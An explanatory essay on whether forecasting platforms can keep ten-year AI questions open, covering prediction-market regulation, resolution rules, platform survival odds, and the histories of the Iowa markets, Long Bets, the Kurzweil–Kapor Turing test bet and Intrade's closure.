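# Can forecasting platforms hold AI questions for ten years? Closures, regulation and design

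## What a ten-year AI question needs from a platform

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect, score or trade predictions about future events such as elections, inflation, wars and progress in artificial intelligence. Some of the AI questions run very far ahead. In December 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus (2023) opened a question on the year by which AI will settle questions on Metaculus itself, and it stops taking forecasts on December 30, 2049. Long-dated questions like this one, meaning those that settle five or more years after they open, have a practical weakness whatever their subject. Someone has to be there at the end to determine the answer, and many forecasting platforms have closed, lost their legal permission or changed their rules within a few years of opening.

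### Platforms that trade money and platforms that keep score

People on a prediction market usually trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, normally one dollar, depending on whether a stated event happens. A "Yes" contract pays if it happens, and a "No" contract pays if it doesn't. In *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, explains that a Yes contract trading at 60 cents is commonly read as about a 60% chance of the event. This reading is less reliable for distant events, because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today.

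Other platforms keep score without taking real-money bets. Metaculus users enter probabilities, and the site combines each user's latest forecast into a community median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Once the answer is known, the site scores every forecaster for accuracy. Some tournaments pay cash prizes, but users stake no money on outcomes. Manifold is a market, but its users trade with play money, so for legal and collateral purposes it is much closer to Metaculus than to a real-money exchange.

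Platforms that let people trade on forecasts for money come under a regulator, which in the United States is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers derivatives, contracts that take their value from something else. A wheat future, a contract to trade wheat at a set price on a later date, takes its value from the price of wheat, while an event contract takes its value from whether an event happens. Since 2010 the act has also defined "swaps" broadly enough to include a payment that depends on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. The act does not define "event contract", as the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes in a footnote, so the agency's authority over these contracts depends on fitting them into older categories.

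If they fit, a market that offers them to the general public must register with the CFTC as a "designated contract market", or licensed exchange. The law firm Dechert notes in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* that every trade on such an exchange must go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and makes sure the winner gets paid. Under the Special Rule, the CFTC can also bar contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Most AI questions fall well outside that list, though one about an AI-run cyberattack might not.

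Several states dispute the CFTC's authority over sports contracts, which they regard as gambling, and the dispute now extends to what counts as a swap. On October 9, 2026, the agency proposed adding certain event contracts to the definition, according to a release published in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the proposal as an attempt to put these markets beyond the reach of states. A ten-year contract listed today would therefore begin under a legal theory that courts and regulators still dispute.

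### One question from opening to resolution

The question "Will AI do X by 2036?" is ambiguous because "by 2036" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last. Metaculus now tells question writers to use "before" instead, and interprets "before 2036" as before midnight UTC on January 1, 2036.

A question's resolution criteria are the written terms that fix what counts as yes, no or a given date. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*, which traders put at 77% in June 2025, resolves Yes if somebody creates and publicly announces an artificial general intelligence by the deadline. The description of such a system includes the capability to reason, plan, think abstractly and learn quickly, so someone will have to judge whether a system can do each of these things.

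Platforms differ in who checks a question's terms before it opens. At Metaculus, any user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. A licensed exchange may self-certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without prior review by the CFTC. On Kalshi, one of the largest licensed exchanges, the terms filed with the CFTC name the "Source Agencies" whose data will decide the payout, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

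Once forecasting starts, traders deposit collateral. If Yes trades at 60 cents, one trader puts up 60 cents for Yes and another puts up 40 cents for No, which together make the dollar that one of them will collect. Kalshi requires each trader's full amount up front and keeps it on the platform for as long as the trader holds the position. A trader who wants out before 2036 can sell early if somebody wants to buy.

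A long question on Metaculus requires continued attention from users rather than money. By default, the site withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed unless the user renews it, and the user earns no score for the gap. To keep a forecast active on a ten-year question, a user has to renew it about once a year, or roughly nine times. The rule keeps outdated forecasts out of the median, but it also makes long questions depend on users who keep returning.

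The last stage is resolution, the decision on how the question turned out, which fixes payouts or scores. The person, committee or procedure that makes this decision is the resolver. At Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve most questions. For a few especially important ones, the site names a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority over the answer. At Kalshi, an internal markets team decides. Metaculus calls the resolution date listed on a question's page "often just a guess", and the real deadline is whatever the criteria state.

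### Four things that must last until 2036

For a ten-year AI question to get from opening to resolution, the platform must keep legal permission to run it, the collateral or the scores, a resolver working from usable criteria, and the public record of forecasts.

Legal permission matters mostly for platforms that take cash stakes. A platform that loses it may have to stop taking trades, and a trader who comes to think 60 cents is too high can then no longer sell. The price stops updating on the day of the order to stop, and readers can't easily tell whether the last few prices reflect opinions about AI or traders hurrying to close their positions. A site without cash stakes offers no contract for the CFTC to regulate, so it depends far less on legal permission.

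If the collateral is lost, the winner of the bet loses the winnings and possibly the stake. Holders can't simply move their positions somewhere safer, either. Robinhood's *Event contract settlement* says that open event contracts do not transfer when a customer moves an account to another firm. On a site like Metaculus, forecasters stand to lose their scores instead. Without scores, they have no track record to show for years of unpaid work, and readers can't tell careful forecasters from careless ones. Even before a platform fails, users who doubt that they will ever receive a score have little reason to return each year and reconsider their forecasts.

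A question's resolution criteria can fail even when the platform is running well. Metaculus says of question writing that "it only gets harder the farther the question looks into the future", and even the failed questions it cites had short horizons. One question on the 2022 price of a ransomware kit relied on a Microsoft report, but that year's edition no longer contained the figure. Another, on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, left the meaning of "ignition" unclear. When criteria fail like this, forecasters get no score and readers never find out whether the crowd was right.

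Questions of the form "Will AI do X?" carry a further risk: Yes can be much easier to establish than No. One credible announcement settles Yes, while No may require showing that nobody anywhere managed it. Metaculus annulled a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million, because nobody could practically establish a No. If the site had resolved such questions Yes but never No, shrewd forecasters would have learned to give them high probabilities whatever they believed. Metaculus therefore annuls questions that lack a clear route to both answers, even when the event has happened.

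The public record is the easiest of the four to forget. In July 2026 Metaculus publicly showed forecasts from about 1,900 people on the arrival of the first general AI system, with a median of November 8, 2030 and a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A historian or policy analyst in 2036 will want to see how that median changed over time and what people argued in the comments, and a site can make both hard to find without closing. When Metaculus merges separate questions into a group, it replaces the old pages with one new page and moves the comments there. The "Metaculus Prediction", a weighted forecast that the site retired in November 2024, is now available only in a specialist tool. Unlike a license or a payout, though, a record can outlive its platform if someone copies it in time.

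### Closure, early settlement, changed rules and void questions

A question can fail to reach resolution in several ways, and people lose different things in each case. If the platform closes, as the Irish market Intrade did in 2013, all its open questions stop.

Settling a question early is fine when the answer is already known. If an AI system clearly meets a question's criteria in 2031, the exchange pays the Yes holders, and Metaculus moves the closing time back to a point when the answer was still uncertain, so that nobody earns points for predicting a known fact. Early settlement is harmful when a platform pays out before anyone knows the answer, for example at the last traded price because it is dropping the contract. Traders get money back, but the payout reflects what they believed in 2031 rather than whether they were right.

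A platform can keep a question open but change the rules forecasters agreed to. Kalshi filed amendments in November 2024 that let the exchange move a contract's expiration date if it cannot measure the outcome on the original date. Metaculus once advised question writers to stop taking forecasts between half and two-thirds of the way to the resolution date, then dropped the advice after changing its scoring system. Under the old guidance, a question running from 2026 to 2036 would have closed to forecasts in 2031 or 2032. Both changes look sensible, but a forecaster who joined under the earlier terms might still object.

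A void question ends without a usable answer. Metaculus resolves it as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Either way, nobody gets a score. When money is involved, someone has to decide how to split the dollar between the Yes and No holders. Under Kalshi's 2024 amendments, the exchange sets a "fair payout allocation" when missing data or some other contingency leaves the outcome unknown. Robinhood mentions a fallback value, such as 50 cents, for a sports contract on a player who never takes part. On a long-shot AI contract, a 50-cent fallback would give a 40-cent profit to someone who bought Yes at 10 cents and a 40-cent loss to someone who bought No at 90, though neither was proved right.

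### The arithmetic of lasting ten years

Closure is the easiest of these to quantify. Let the closure rate h be the chance that a platform stops operating in a given year. If h is constant, the platform survives T years with probability (1−h)^T.

| Closure rate per year | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 7% |

A 5% annual closure rate is tolerable in any single year, but over ten years two platforms in five would close. At that rate, a question that runs to 2050, like the one Metaculus opened in 2023, would probably lose its host.

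Data on ordinary companies give some support to the assumption of a constant rate. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009 and found that a firm's chance of disappearing barely depended on its age. It estimated the rate at 5% to 6% a year, which implies ten-year survival of 56% to 60%. These figures are rough guides at best for a forecasting site. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of the disappearances, and a platform that changes owners may keep its questions open. Listed companies are also larger and better funded than most forecasting platforms. There have been too few platforms for a rate based on their own closures to rest on more than a small number of cases.

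Age may matter more for small organizations. An old finding in sociology, the "liability of newness", is that young ones die more often. Daepp and colleagues, however, found fewer deaths in listed firms' first few years than a constant rate predicts, probably because new firms are still spending their starting capital. A grant-funded site might well follow that pattern and be safe until the grant runs out. Death rates also differ between eras. A later paper with nearly the same title, *On the Mortality of Companies*, shows that start-ups from 1947 to 1954 died faster than those founded since 1994.

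When the closure rate varies, the chance of surviving the decade is the product of each year's survival chance. A new platform with a 10% risk of closing in each of its first three years and 2% in each of the next seven has a 63% chance of lasting all ten. A flat 5% rate gives 60%, so it is a fair approximation for a new platform. It is too pessimistic for a platform that has already survived the first three years, which has an 87% chance of lasting the other seven.

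Closure is only one threat. A ten-year question needs four things to last until 2036: permission, collateral or scores, a resolver and criteria, and a record. If each has a 90% chance of lasting, and those chances are independent, the chance that all four last is about 66% (0.9⁴).

The four requirements are probably not independent, because they usually depend on the same organization. One lost court case could end the permission, tie up the collateral, scatter the staff who resolve questions and take the website offline. When failures tend to happen together, the chance that nothing fails is higher than under independence. If permission has a 90% chance of holding, and each of the other three has a 97% chance given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 82%. Conflicts between requirements lower the joint chance. For example, an exchange may keep its license by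 rewriting the terms of a contract that the regulator dislikes. However the requirements are linked, if each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is between 60% and 90%.

Shared causes are probably the stronger influence on a small platform, so 66% would be too low if the 90% figures were right. But a 90% chance over ten years implies a failure rate of only about 1% a year, a fifth of the rate at which Daepp and colleagues saw established companies disappear.

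## 1988 to 2003: the Iowa markets, Foresight Exchange and Long Bets

The University of Iowa opened a small market on the 1988 presidential election. It grew into a market that was still running in November 2026, when Gruca and Rietz (2026) compared its midterm prices with Kalshi's in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*. At a closure rate of 5% a year, a platform has about a 14% chance of lasting those 38 years. We can't estimate the true closure rate from one survivor, because people tend to study the markets that lasted. But how the Iowa market got its permission is well documented, because the CFTC later released the letters.

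### A market that staff agreed to leave alone

The Iowa professors wanted to know whether a market could predict elections better than opinion polls. Traders bought shares that paid out in proportion to a candidate's popular vote, so a share in a candidate who won 40% paid 40 cents. By late 1991 the professors had run nine markets, including several on European elections. Their American markets had operated only inside Iowa, where the state attorney general's office had assured them that they were breaking no state law.

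For 1992 the organizers wanted to admit traders from the whole country and expected about twenty universities to join. That raised the possibility that the Commodity Exchange Act applied to them. In December 1991 George Neumann, an economics professor at Iowa, wrote to the CFTC's chairman to ask whether it did. According to the CFTC's index of the correspondence, *No-Action Letters Concerning the University of Iowa's Iowa Electronic Markets* (2005), staff replied on February 5, 1992 with a no-action letter, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement if stated conditions hold.

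CFTC staff based their promise on the facts Neumann had given them. Four professors would run the market without pay, for academic purposes only. The university would take no commissions, and nobody would advertise. Fewer than 1,000 people would trade, mostly students and faculty, and none could put in more than $500. Most traders had been putting in $25 or less.

This permission applied only to the 1992 markets and reflected the view of one CFTC division, not the commissioners. Staff gave no opinion on state law and warned that any change in the facts might change their answer.

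The university then asked for a broader letter, and staff granted it on June 18, 1993. The CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008) describes the new letter as covering contracts on elections, economic indicators and certain exchange rates. Each submarket can admit between 1,000 and 2,000 traders, and each trader can risk up to $500 in it, so no submarket can hold more than $1 million. Staff still did not decide whether the law applied to the market.

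The limits probably help to explain why the arrangement lasted. A Reuters story from April 1996, which Allen (1996) reposted in *Idea Futures*, reported trading of several thousand dollars a day, too little to enrich an operator or ruin many customers. But the same limits make the Iowa markets poorly suited to a ten-year AI question. The professors would need a new letter to list "Will an AI do X before 2036?" because it is not about an election, an economic indicator or an exchange rate. Iowa's long run also does not show that staff letters are safe in general, because CFTC staff later withdrew one from PredictIt, a political market that opened in 2014.

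### Play money at the Foresight Exchange

The Foresight Exchange operated without a no-action letter. Volunteers ran the site, and users bought and sold claims about the future with play money. Without real-money stakes or fees, a site like this has no obvious income to pay for a server or for someone to judge a claim that comes due in twenty years.

In its 2008 release, the CFTC linked to Foresight Exchange's list of retired claims and gave the world's population in 2050 as an example of what an event contract might cover. The link shows that the list was public in 2008, but not that anyone has kept the site working since.

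People were also trading on AI's arrival by this time. In 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, set up an "Idea Futures" market for its senior members. Despite the similar name, it may have had no connection to the Foresight Exchange. At the next year's gathering, members added two claims about how and when AI would appear, according to the institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). They argued more over claims about when a nanotechnology prize would be awarded, and the odds on those claims swung back and forth. The organization awarding the prize could settle those claims, but there was no equivalent body to decide when AI had arrived.

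### The Pentagon's market of 2003

The Iowa group also took part in a government project that ended before anyone could trade. In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began paying two small firms to find out whether prediction markets could help with national security. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked on one of the two projects, the Policy Analysis Market, and gives an insider's account of it in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

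The team chose eight countries in the Middle East. For each country and quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement. With a few global measures, such as world trade and US military casualties, this came to about a hundred basic markets. The team also wanted traders to price combinations, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect the stability of its neighbors.

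The plan had originally covered the whole world. The team cut it back because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, charged too much to judge afterwards how unstable each country had been, even though each question ran for a single quarter. The team had budgeted only $50,000 to subsidize trading and limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

On July 28, 2003, days before registration was due to open, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference against DARPA's planned futures market. The project's website had listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as examples of events people might trade on. In a Senate floor speech that day, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, Dorgan (2003) called the idea "unbelievably stupid" and threatened to end it by cutting off its funding. The two senators told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the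 government had already spent more than $500,000 on the project, and the Pentagon wanted $8 million more over two years.

The next morning, Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced at a hearing that the Pentagon had agreed to drop the program (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*).

Hanson calls the senators' charge false, because the team never planned to take bets on individual terrorist attacks, and complains that nobody in Congress asked about this before the cancellation. The complaint seems fair for the hundred basic markets, but it is weaker as a defense of the website, which publicly displayed the assassination example. The project was already in trouble because the Senate had voted to remove funding from the whole DARPA office that housed it, over privacy worries about a different program. Senator Ron Wyden's office,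 in *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), welcomed the cancellation as a step toward shutting that program down too.

Forrest Nelson of the Iowa Electronic Markets, who had worked on the Pentagon research, thought a different design could have survived. In *Is there a future for futures trading?* (Nextgov, 2004), he said his group had wanted a small, closed market for intelligence officers that the public would never have heard of. That might have avoided the scandal, but it would have left no public record. A licensed exchange that offered Arafat-style contracts today would risk a ban under the Special Rule.

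### How a Long Bet works

Long Bets has no market price at all. It is a register of wagers, each between two sides, and the Long Now Foundation of San Francisco, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, launched it in 2002. Business Insider traces the start-up money to two grants from Jeff Bezos. The procedure, as Long Bets sets it out in its rules, goes like this:

1. Someone publishes a prediction under their real name, with an argument for it, and pays a $50 fee. The subject has to matter to society or science. The prediction must run for at least two years, and there is no upper limit.
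2. A challenger offers a counterargument. If the predictor accepts, the two agree on a stake of at least $200 each, and the foundation approves the bet.
3. Both sides pay in full on the spot. The money counts as a donation to the foundation, and each bettor names a charity to receive the winnings.
4. The foundation invests the stakes. It takes half of the growth to maintain the service, and the other half adds to the prize.
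5. When the term ends, the bettors settle the matter themselves if both are alive and agree. Otherwise the foundation decides who won.

Step 3 lets the scheme operate in a country that, in the words of the rules, "outlaws private gambling". A bettor gives the money away on the first day and can never get it back, so no trader needs to sell early and no winner can claim a payout. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on the foundation, which holds the money and judges disputes. The foundation admits that it cannot legally guarantee that the winnings will reach the chosen charity. If that charity has disappeared and the winner is dead, the foundation picks the closest substitute it can find.

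Long Bets always uses even odds, so a bet gives much less information than a market price. A reader learns that two people disagreed enough to risk money, but not whether either thought the chance was 70% or 99%.

### What the foundation's half costs the bettors

In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), Jeff Kaufman calculated how confident of winning a bettor must be for a bet to beat investing the money for charity. Suppose each side stakes $1,000 for ten years, and investments return 7% a year. If a bettor invested the $1,000 instead, it would grow to about $1,967. The winner's charity gets the original $2,000 plus half the growth on it, about $2,967 in all.

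In general, if a dollar grows to G dollars by the end, the bettor's own stake would have grown to G, and the winning charity gets 1 + G for each dollar a side put in. A bettor who expects to win with probability p comes out ahead when p(1 + G) is greater than G, or

p > G / (1 + G).

For a ten-year bet at 7%, that threshold is 66%, and for a 27-year bet it is 86%. If the foundation took nothing, the threshold would be 50% for a bet of any length. Kaufman calculates that a bettor who is 60% sure breaks even at six years and one who is 75% sure breaks even at sixteen, and that both lose money on longer bets. He is surprised that an organization devoted to long-term thinking would penalize long bets so heavily.

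The calculation also assumes that Long Bets will still exist. If it has a 90% chance of surviving, and the money would otherwise be lost, the threshold for a ten-year bet rises from 66% to about 74%.

There is a case for the fee, however. Somebody has to keep the record online and be ready to judge, and half of ten years' growth on a minimum bet comes to less than $200. People who only want publicity may not mind charity losing a few dollars either. In *Long Term Bets*, Kaufman says he usually bets with friends and confirms by email, and sees Long Bets as most useful when the two sides have very little trust in each other. Strangers making a bet that runs for decades are close to that situation.

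### The Buffett bet and its collateral

The best-known Long Bet ran from January 1, 2008 to December 31, 2017. Warren Buffett, who runs the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, predicted that the S&P 500 index of large American companies would beat a selection of hedge funds after all fees. Protégé Partners, a New York asset manager, took the other side and picked five "funds of funds", which each invest in many hedge funds.

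The two sides wanted $1 million to be available when the bet ended. Each put up about $320,000, and the combined $640,000 or so went into a zero-coupon Treasury bond, which pays a fixed sum at maturity and no interest before then. The Long Now Foundation held the bond, according to Fortune's *The Warren Buffett hedge fund bet tightens* (2011). The money had to grow about 4.6% a year to reach $1 million in ten years. With the US government as the debtor, it's hard to think of safer collateral for a ten-year question.

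Then interest rates fell and bond prices rose. *Buffett gains ground in hedge fund bet* (Loomis, 2012) reported that the bond was already worth about $930,000 by early 2012. It could earn only a little over 1% a year from then on, so the bettors started looking for a better investment. They first proposed putting half the money into Berkshire shares and half into a fund that Protégé ran. This failed because the foundation would have had to become a partner in the fund but did not meet the legal definition of a "qualified purchaser".

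So they agreed to sell the bond and put all the money into Berkshire shares. In case the shares fell, Buffett gave the foundation the right to sell them to him for $1 million at the end of the bet. If he had died, his estate would have had to honor this.

The change made money, but it made the collateral worse in one respect, because it replaced a promise from the US Treasury with one from a bettor, backed by shares in his own company. If Berkshire had collapsed, the shares and the guarantee might have failed together, leaving Protégé's charity short even after a Protégé win. Protégé could accept that risk because it knew who the other bettor was. An exchange with thousands of anonymous holders couldn't renegotiate the collateral of an open contract in this way.

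The hedge funds lost 23.9% in the crash of 2008, while Buffett's index fund lost 37%. The index fund took the lead only in the fifth year. The Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet* reports that the index fund finished with a return of 7.1% a year and the hedge funds with 2.2%, and that Buffett's charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received $2.2 million.

Even a bet about numbers was hard for the public to check, because Protégé never published the names of its five funds. Buffett received their annual audits, but the public has to take the losing side's figures on trust. One fund also shut down in 2017, before the bet ended. Buffett's final scorecard, which Hedge Fund Alpha reposted, averages that fund's returns over the nine years it existed.

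### The bet on the Turing test

The first Long Bet is a long-term question about AI, and it has outlasted most of the platforms that came after it. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

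Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from having a body and living a life, that people never write much of it down, and that a machine could not pick it up from books. Kurzweil expected cheap computing power to supply the hardware of intelligence and brain scans to supply the software.

Turing left out most of the practical details of his test, such as how long a conversation should last, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to add them. Their rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, give the decision to a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send a delegate, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. Because the bet lasts 27 years, the rules sensibly allow for either man being unavailable by the end. The Long Now Foundation would then fill his seat with someone who shares his views, using the essay he wrote in 2002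 as a guide.

The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. In each trial, every judge spends two hours chatting online with each of the four candidates, the three foils and the computer. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all. A session has at least three trials. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
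- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils. If the judges give it a 2, a 3 and a 4, for example, its median is 3, and it needs two foils with medians of 3 or lower.

The rules also clarify the word "by", so Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. They call for at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. They also define a "Human" as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. That must have seemed a remote concern in 2002, but read strictly, the definition might now exclude anyone who regularly works with an AI model, which could make judges and foils difficult to find. The bettors can change a rule that proves unfair or unworkable, and the committee can do so if either bettor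 is unavailable.

In 2014, the promoters of a chatbot named Eugene Goostman prematurely declared the Turing test passed after it convinced enough judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. The Daily Dot pointed out that this fell far short of the bet's terms. Kurzweil, who stood to gain from a pass, wasn't impressed either. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript, did not claim victory and expected a long run of dubious claims.

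The evidence is much stronger now. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a study in which judges took the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56% of the time, statistically no different from the people it competed with. Language models learn mainly from text, so the progress came by the route Kapor had ruled out and without the brain scans Kurzweil expected. But the study did not follow the bet's procedure, and the newest systems may not have faced a comparable test. In September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, but for Turing's game it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

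The bet is therefore still open. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) uses the bet's terms, and 525 forecasters have put the chance at 85%. Kurzweil can call a session and supply the computer at any time before the deadline if he finds the money to pay for it, but the foundation need not run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

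## 1999 to 2014: Intrade and its closure

Intrade, a prediction market run from Dublin, owed its customers the money they deposited, whereas people who make a Long Bet give their stakes away on the first day. Journalists often quoted Intrade's odds during the 2012 American presidential race, and academics used its prices as data. It stopped trading on March 10, 2013, while customers still held contracts on the 2016 presidential election.

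### From sports exchange to prediction market

Accounts of Intrade's founding disagree. The company traced its origins to a "Global Sports Exchange" of 1999 in a press release that appears in Blackman's *Updates from Intrade* (2013). Midas Oracle, a website about prediction markets, starts its timeline, *HISTORY* (2007), with TradeSports, a betting exchange that John Delaney launched in Ireland in 2002, and puts the purchase of Intrade later. But the parent company, Trade Exchange Network (TEN), had owned Intrade since at least 2001, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012). By 2004 TEN had four trading sites, including Intrade and TradeSports. Obituaries called Delaney, the chief executive, Intrade's founder, but The Currency disputes this in *Unpredictable part 1*.

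A share on Intrade paid $10 or nothing. Customers who expected a Yes bought shares, those who expected a No sold them, and Intrade froze both sides' full stakes in their accounts until the question resolved.

Under this design the company took no risk of its own and always had enough to pay, as long as it left the frozen money alone. In *A Prediction Market Mystery*, the economist Rajiv Sethi (2013) notes that Intrade assured customers that "your funds are held in segregated accounts with banks in Ireland", but that nothing was in place to make it keep this promise. The firm had fewer than half a dozen employees at its headquarters and held $5.7 million of members' money at the end of 2011 (Halpin and Humphries, 2013, *Betting site Intrade halts trading over irregularities*).

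### The order of 2005

Intrade's legal trouble in the United States began with contracts on prices. The CFTC banned trading commodity options outside licensed exchanges, with few exceptions. The ban covered binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing. On September 29, 2005, the CFTC issued an order finding that TEN had broken this ban from at least January 2003 to May 2005. The order named contracts on crude oil, gold, the euro, the yen and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements.

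TEN settled the day the CFTC brought the case. It paid $150,000 and agreed to stop offering Americans the banned contracts. Whenever American customers tried to order one, TEN had to show them a pop-up notice saying which contracts were open to them. It also had to keep a contact in the United States for the CFTC's requests.

In the same month, TEN filed a notice on Intrade's behalf to operate as an "exempt board of trade", a lightly regulated market open only to "eligible contract participants". To qualify, an individual needed more than $10 million in assets, or more than $5 million if the trade hedged a risk to something they owned or owed. Intrade never asked its American users about their assets.

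In December 2011 CFTC staff began checking whether TEN had kept its promises, and found none of the promised pop-ups. In February 2012 TEN's American lawyer left his firm and stopped representing TEN, which named no replacement. The CFTC wrote to TEN on March 8, giving it until March 23 to comply, and sued eight months later.

### The lawsuit and the American exit

The CFTC filed its complaint on November 26, 2012, twenty days after the presidential election. It accused TEN and Intrade of selling Americans illegal options between September 2007 and June 2012, and TEN of violating the 2005 order. It also accused Intrade of falsely certifying, in filings in 2009 and 2010, that only eligible contract participants traded on its site.

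The contracts that the CFTC listed as examples covered gold, the euro, a recession in 2011, the failure of 75 or more American banks, and military action against North Korea, but not elections. Intrade responded that same day by shutting Americans out of the whole site. The Associated Press (2012) reported that they had until December 23 to close their positions, after which Intrade would assign a "fair market value" to any still open. An American with a contract on a distant AI milestone would have lost it along with any contracts on gold. Americans also had no licensed exchange for political contracts, because the CFTC had used the Special Rule earlier that year to block an exchange from listing them.

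Trading then collapsed. Intrade had 52,166 trades from January 1 to the eve of the halt, compared with a million in all of 2012, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *More On InTrade Shutdown* (Blackman, 2013). The daily average fell from about 2,700 trades to about 760. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since 2012 was an election year.

### The halt of March 2013

On the night of March 10, Intrade announced that it had to stop trading immediately because of "circumstances recently discovered", which might include financial irregularities. It said that all open positions were closed and that nobody could withdraw money.

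Intrade settled each contract "at fair market value as of the close of business on March 10", which Sethi takes to mean current prices. The Irish Times reported 32,576 open positions that evening (*Intrade ceases trading activity*, 2013). The busiest contracts were on who would succeed Pope Benedict XVI and whether the Democrats would win the White House in 2016. The cardinals elected Pope Francis three days later, so customers who had bet on him received a price from before the vote.

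Intrade's auditor, the Dublin accounting firm Caulfield Dunne, had already questioned the 2011 accounts in a report signed on February 4, 2013. The firm said it had not obtained all the information it considered necessary. It found "insufficient documentation" for payments into bank accounts in the name of "a deceased former director" and to other third parties. The director was Delaney, who had died near the summit of Mount Everest in May 2011.

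The press put these payments at $2.6 million, and several reports described the whole sum as money paid to Delaney. The breakdown in The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million* is more complicated:

| Paid by | Paid to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Intrade | Delaney | €1.07 million |
| TEN | Delaney | €612,283 |
| TEN | An unnamed third party | €265,483 |

The three amounts add up to €1.95 million, or about $2.5 million at the April 2013 exchange rate. Without the third party's share, the total is about $2.2 million, so the headline figure probably includes money that did not go to Delaney. Both companies recorded the payments as debts owed to them, so the directors expected to get the money back. The accounts don't show whether Delaney had taken loans, drawn unrecorded pay, or taken the money without permission.

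### The shortfall and the repayments

Ronald Bernstein, who had become a director in November 2012, led the investigation. The company compared its cash with the balances shown to members and found $700,000 missing, according to the Irish Examiner's *Intrade finds $700,000 shortfall*. Bernstein told customers on April 5 that Intrade would become insolvent without a quick remedy.

CNNMoney's *Intrade faces liquidation* (2013) reported that Bernstein asked members with more than $1,000 in their accounts for "forbearance". They would receive half their money soon and rely on his "solemn promise" for the rest. Members had until April 16 to agree. Bernstein also said the company intended to pursue claims of more than $3.5 million against two parties he did not name.

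Enough members evidently agreed, because the company did not go into liquidation that spring. In November 2013 it announced that it would restore all the withheld money to members' accounts by November 18. It did not say in the announcement where the money came from. Talks with an investor in April had produced no deal, according to O'Halloran's *Online betting business Intrade set to be wound up next week*.

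Members who had agreed to wait got everything back about eight months after the halt, if Intrade kept its word. The evidence is the company's own statement, and Intrade had good reason to sound reassuring because it hoped to reopen. In June 2014 it still planned to pay out the remaining accounts by the end of that year. As late as November 2014 it told visitors that it was "working very hard" to resolve the American case so that it could resume business.

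It never did. A year later, Intrade and TEN called meetings of their creditors for December 3, 2015 and nominated a liquidator.

Researchers also lost a source of live price data, although Intrade had said it would keep its systems running to preserve its information. Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) describes an interactive map that used Intrade's prices to color each American state by its odds of voting Democratic or Republican. The project ended when Intrade closed.

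### What a 2016 contract paid in 2013

The contract on a Democratic win in 2016 illustrates what early settlement cost each side. Reports of the halt don't give its last price, so this example assumes it was $6. It also assumes that one customer had bought 200 shares from another at $5, so each had put up $1,000. Donald Trump won, so the contract would have settled at zero.

| | Buyer (expected a Democratic win) | Seller (expected a Democratic loss) |
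|---|---|---|
| Put up at $5 a share | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Credited on March 10, 2013 at $6 a share | $1,200 | $800 |
| Would have received after the 2016 election | $0 | $2,000 |

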